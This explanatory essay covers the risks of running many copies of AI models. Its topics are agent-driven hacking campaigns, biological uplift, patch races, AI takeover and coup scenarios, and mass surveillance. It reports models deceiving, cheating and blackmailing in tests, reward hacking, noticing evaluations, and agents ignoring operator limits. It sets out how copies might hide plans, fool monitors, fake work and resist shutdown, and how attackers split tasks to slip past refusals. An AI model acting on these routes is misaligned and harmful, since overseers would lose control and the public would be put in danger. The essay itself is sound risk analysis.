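By August 2026 this method had spread to every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including people working alone, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In a Russian espionage operation, agents checked whether security products detected the group's software and, if so, altered it until they no longer detected it. A new detection method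 used to slow an attacker down for some time, but agents this fast can make the delay very short. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

The largest count comes from the security company GreyNoise, cited in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026). At the end of August 2026, one operator directed a few hundred agents at a print-management program with two recently disclosed flaws. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. When the full campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, about half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator needed only a cheap open-weight model, not a frontier one.

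The state-backed 2025 group had managed only a handful of intrusions. Comparing that with the 395 victims exaggerates the progress, because they all used the same program and one working method was enough for all of them. But the comparison does show that a wide attack now needs little labour. Anthropic could ban the 2025 group's accounts, but nobody can ban an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

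### Weapons that need only one expert

Biological attacks depend less on running many copies. One copy with expert knowledge might be enough to help one person, so the danger grows with the number of people who have access to such a copy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that few people who want to kill on a huge scale have the skill to do it, partly because they rarely have the patience and discipline to become experts. A model could give them that skill.

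Suppose one person in a million has the motive to carry out an attack and one in ten thousand has the skill. If the two were unrelated, probably at most one person on Earth would have both. If a model gave everyone the skill, about 8,000 people would have both. These numbers are invented, and would-be attackers would still need materials, equipment and months of effort.

By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several areas relevant to a biological attack. The company added a separate filter to block dangerous biological answers, and on some models this filter accounts for nearly 5% of inference spending. Amodei worries that competitors will leave out such a filter to save money. He thinks the best objection to concern about biological attacks is that very few people would try one, even with help. He doesn't expect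 an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he considers the risk serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

Extra copies help defenders less against disease than in software, because a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly.

### When do defenders gain from copies?

Software defenders can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every user. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this went faster than its work with open-source projects because the companies were repairing their own code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized Anthropic's larger search with Mythos Preview, saying that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that Anthropic was withholding details, and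 that the model was no better than others at finding flaws. Mozilla's results support Anthropic's view that the search was useful, but Schneier is right that repairs have been slow.

Getting a model first helps defenders only if their lead is long enough to fix the flaws it finds. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If users take another 30 days to install the patch, defenders need a lead of at least 44 days over attackers with an equally good model. Because copies of a model are alike, attackers who later run the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which the defenders will already have repaired.

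Publishing a patch starts a second race, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. The print-management campaign began four days after the flaws became public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Symantec's Dick O'Brien advises organisations to assume attackers will get through and prepare to limit the damage.

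Defenders are best placed where one team controls the code and updates install automatically, as in a browser. Attackers gain most from moving first against schools, hospitals and small firms that install updates late, particularly when a later patch can't undo the harm, as with stolen records.

### Could copies no cleverer than people overpower humanity?

The operator of the print-management campaign had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, and they ignored the list. Karnofsky's argument in the Cold Takes post concerns a far larger loss of control. It has four premises:

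1. Each copy can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely.
2. There are hundreds of millions of copies, and they can earn money to pay for more.
3. The copies coordinate with one another against people.
4. They can obtain property and servers that people are unable to shut down.

Karnofsky concludes from these that the copies could defeat all of humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. Several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack Earth using only the internet. The copies could hire or deceive people, control robots and military equipment remotely, and research weapons.

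In this post he assumes that copies would turn against people "for some weird reason" and asks what would happen next. He doesn't argue that they would, so the conclusion is only as likely as that assumption.

Karnofsky's premise about the number of copies is now the easiest to accept. Li and Bye forecast tens to hundreds of millions of agents by the end of 2027, which is on the scale he had in mind. But the agents' skills are still too uneven to satisfy his first premise. The forecast also includes models from several companies, and most of the agents would be busy with customers' work.

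### Would the copies share a goal?

Copies have similar tendencies, but each follows its own instructions, so two that negotiate for rival companies will work against each other. Karnofsky's premise would hold only if the weights contained an aim strong enough to override those instructions in a great many situations.

If one copy of a model is hostile, the others probably are too, because they are all the same model. Suppose a company employs a million people, each with a 1% chance of wanting to harm it. It will have about 10,000 hostile employees among 990,000 others who could stop them. Now suppose it instead runs a million copies of one model, with a 1% chance that training has given the model a hostile aim. The average number of hostile workers is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance of having none and a 1% chance of having a million. Real copies fall between these two cases, because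 different contexts bring out different behaviour.

Karnofsky disputes the common argument that many AI systems would keep one another in check, saying that this fails if the systems prefer to cooperate against people. Amodei adds that companies use similar training methods, which could fail in similar ways, and that a small share of hostile copies might do great damage if attack is easier than defence. These arguments show that the number of companies is a poor measure of protection if all their models have learned the same harmful tendency, but they don't show that systems from rival companies would cooperate.

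### Could people notice, and switch them off?

A secret plan becomes harder to keep as more copies join it. To coordinate, they usually have to exchange messages, which leave records on the developer's servers. If each of a million copies had a one in 100,000 chance of revealing the plan, the chance that none did would be less than one in 20,000. But copies with the same hostile tendency might not need to discuss a plan beforehand. Each could behave well until it saw a good opportunity, and many might recognise the same one.

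Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. In his scenario, scattered incidents don't lead the world to stop using AI. He compares the AIs to people in a revolution, who avoid hopeless individual attacks on the government and then rise together when they think they can win.

Speed makes copies harder to supervise. If each copy writes ten times as fast as a person reads, keeping up with it takes ten people. Developers therefore use other models as monitors. A monitor with the same weights as the copies it watches may share their blind spots or, in the worst case, their aims.

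Every copy also needs chips and electricity, which people can cut off. At NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, a million copies of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 16 megawatts for their chips, and 100 million would need about 1,600. Someone might rent 16 megawatts of computing capacity without attracting much attention, but 1,600 would be very hard to hide. A population of copies large enough to rival humanity would have to stay in known data centres for a long time.

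Karnofsky suggests that copies could do that. They might exploit security holes in a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. They could also recruit people to buy property and rent servers for them. Faking the work would be difficult on a large scale, because customers notice when results don't arrive, and producing real results would occupy chips the copies could otherwise use for their own purposes. The more serious problem is that people may not want to switch off systems they depend on. If hospitals, banks and power companies all ran on copies of one model, shutting it down would itself be a disaster, and officials might hesitate until they were certain of the danger.

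### Amodei's version and the replies to it

Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends on how likely it is to make that choice. He rejects the view that trained models simply do as people ask, because companies have seen models deceive, cheat and blackmail in tests. He also rejects the claim that advanced AI will inevitably seek power.

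Some argue that AI models will inevitably seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. On this view, a model that practises many kinds of task might learn to seek power in general, then seek it in the real world. Amodei objects that this assumes a model consistently pursues one narrow goal. In Anthropic's research, models seem to take on a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training strengthens some of these. Amodei has a broader worry that training is so complicated that a model might develop destructive tendencies for many reasons. For example, it might imitate rebellious machines in science fiction or take a moral idea to an extreme.

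Such failures can be strange. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. They solved the problem by telling Claude it was allowed to cheat on those tasks, so cheating no longer affected its view of itself.

Critics say that experiments like these are artificial and push models into bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar unnoticed traps, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks. Testing before release offers only limited reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internals to make it believe it wasn't being tested.

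Opinions about the overall risk differ widely. Amodei thinks the danger is real but that first principles don't show it to be probable, and that the odds of overcoming AI's risks are good. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expected AI takeover and human extinction if nothing changed, and put the chance of a good future at about 25% to 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow, which is a reason to doubt the fastest scenarios, since copies can control factories, weapons and payments only after organisations connect them. Kokotajlo argues that competition between the United States and China would push governments to make those connections quickly.

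The experiments are good evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that hundreds of millions of copies would pursue one harmful aim together for long enough to defeat people. The 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face came closest to this, but the attack was a single incident with a limited target.

### Power without other people's cooperation

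Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and company owners have needed staff. These people can refuse, resign or warn the public. Amodei argues that their ability to do so limits how repressive an autocracy can be, and that copies of a model could remove this limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed, and a handful of people could operate an army of drones.

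Suppose an illegal order requires 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.004%. If 1,000 copies of one model replace them and all respond alike, the chance is 99%. The real difference is smaller, because people's decisions aren't independent and armies have obeyed many terrible orders. But soldiers sometimes refuse, and a leader can't be sure beforehand that they won't.

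Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make coups easier in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody involved in training a model could give it a secret loyalty, which every copy would have, including those that an army or ministry uses. And a small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan, persuade or attack.

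Running many copies of a model could let a government monitor a population without recruiting huge numbers of people to do it. Suppose a government recorded ten million people who each spoke 15,000 words a day. It would need about 1.25 million people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, to get through the transcripts. By Epoch AI's corrected estimate for Kimi K2.6, a single rack of 72 chips could read a day's transcripts in about 17 hours and write a short summary of every few thousand words. The government would still have to record and transcribe the speech, and the model would misjudge many people.

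Kokotajlo's version of the argument depends on copies of a model sharing the same values. He told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten "minds" would "decide almost everything". Ten million copies of ten models would have about ten sets of values between them, whereas ten million human officials would each have their own. Kokotajlo notes that nobody yet knows how to specify what the models' values should be. Giving the copies different instructions would add some variety, but the companies that run the models could change those instructions too.

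### What could keep power spread out?

Competition between developers helps prevent concentrated power as long as none of them gets far ahead. Amodei worries that the leader could use its AI to build better AI and extend its lead. Even if several great powers had their own copies and none could conquer the others, each government could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

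Open weights make exclusive control of a model harder, but a protest movement would still have far fewer chips than a government. A society that relies on open weights to limit its rulers has to accept more attacks by small groups, like the print-management campaign.

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with a coup. Every copy would then refuse, so a ruler who could once replace a disobedient general would have to replace the model. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusal away. The espionage group showed that people giving a model orders can hide the purpose and divide up the work to get its help with something it would otherwise reject.

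Anyone who used AI to seize power would have dismissed the people who could have controlled it, and so would have to trust it completely. If the model had aims of its own, it would then be much better placed to pursue them. Preventing secret loyalties in models therefore reduces both the risk that a person seizes power and the risk that people lose control of AI. It requires outsiders to inspect how developers train their models.

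Amodei, who runs an AI company, suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He also thinks that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee military AI directly. Kokotajlo wants companies to tell the public promptly when AI takes over their research, and wants governments to develop ways to verify how each other's chips are used. Such measures would do more than promises, which a company can break in private.

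### Benefits for defence, medicine and safety research

Defenders already benefit from adding skilled labour at short notice. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the huge amount of data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped a bank in the company's security programme stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A small bank or school can't employ a team of investigators just in case, but it could run a hundred copies of a model for the few hours it needs them.

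In medicine, speed could matter most during an epidemic. If infections double every five days, a vaccine that is ready 20 days sooner arrives when only a sixteenth as many people have caught the disease. Copies could compare thousands of vaccine designs at once and watch hospital records for the first signs of an outbreak. Trials and manufacturing would still take time, so much of the benefit would come from preparing designs and tests in advance.

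Copying gives safety researchers an unlimited supply of identical subjects, which nobody studying people has ever had. They can put 10,000 copies in the same situation, change one detail for half of them, and see how much difference it makes. They can also look inside the model. Amodei says Anthropic can identify tens of millions of features in Claude that correspond to concepts people understand, and can strengthen some of them to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers used this kind of method to make a model believe that nobody was testing it. Copies can do much of this work, but people have to check it especially carefully when the copies are studying their own weights.
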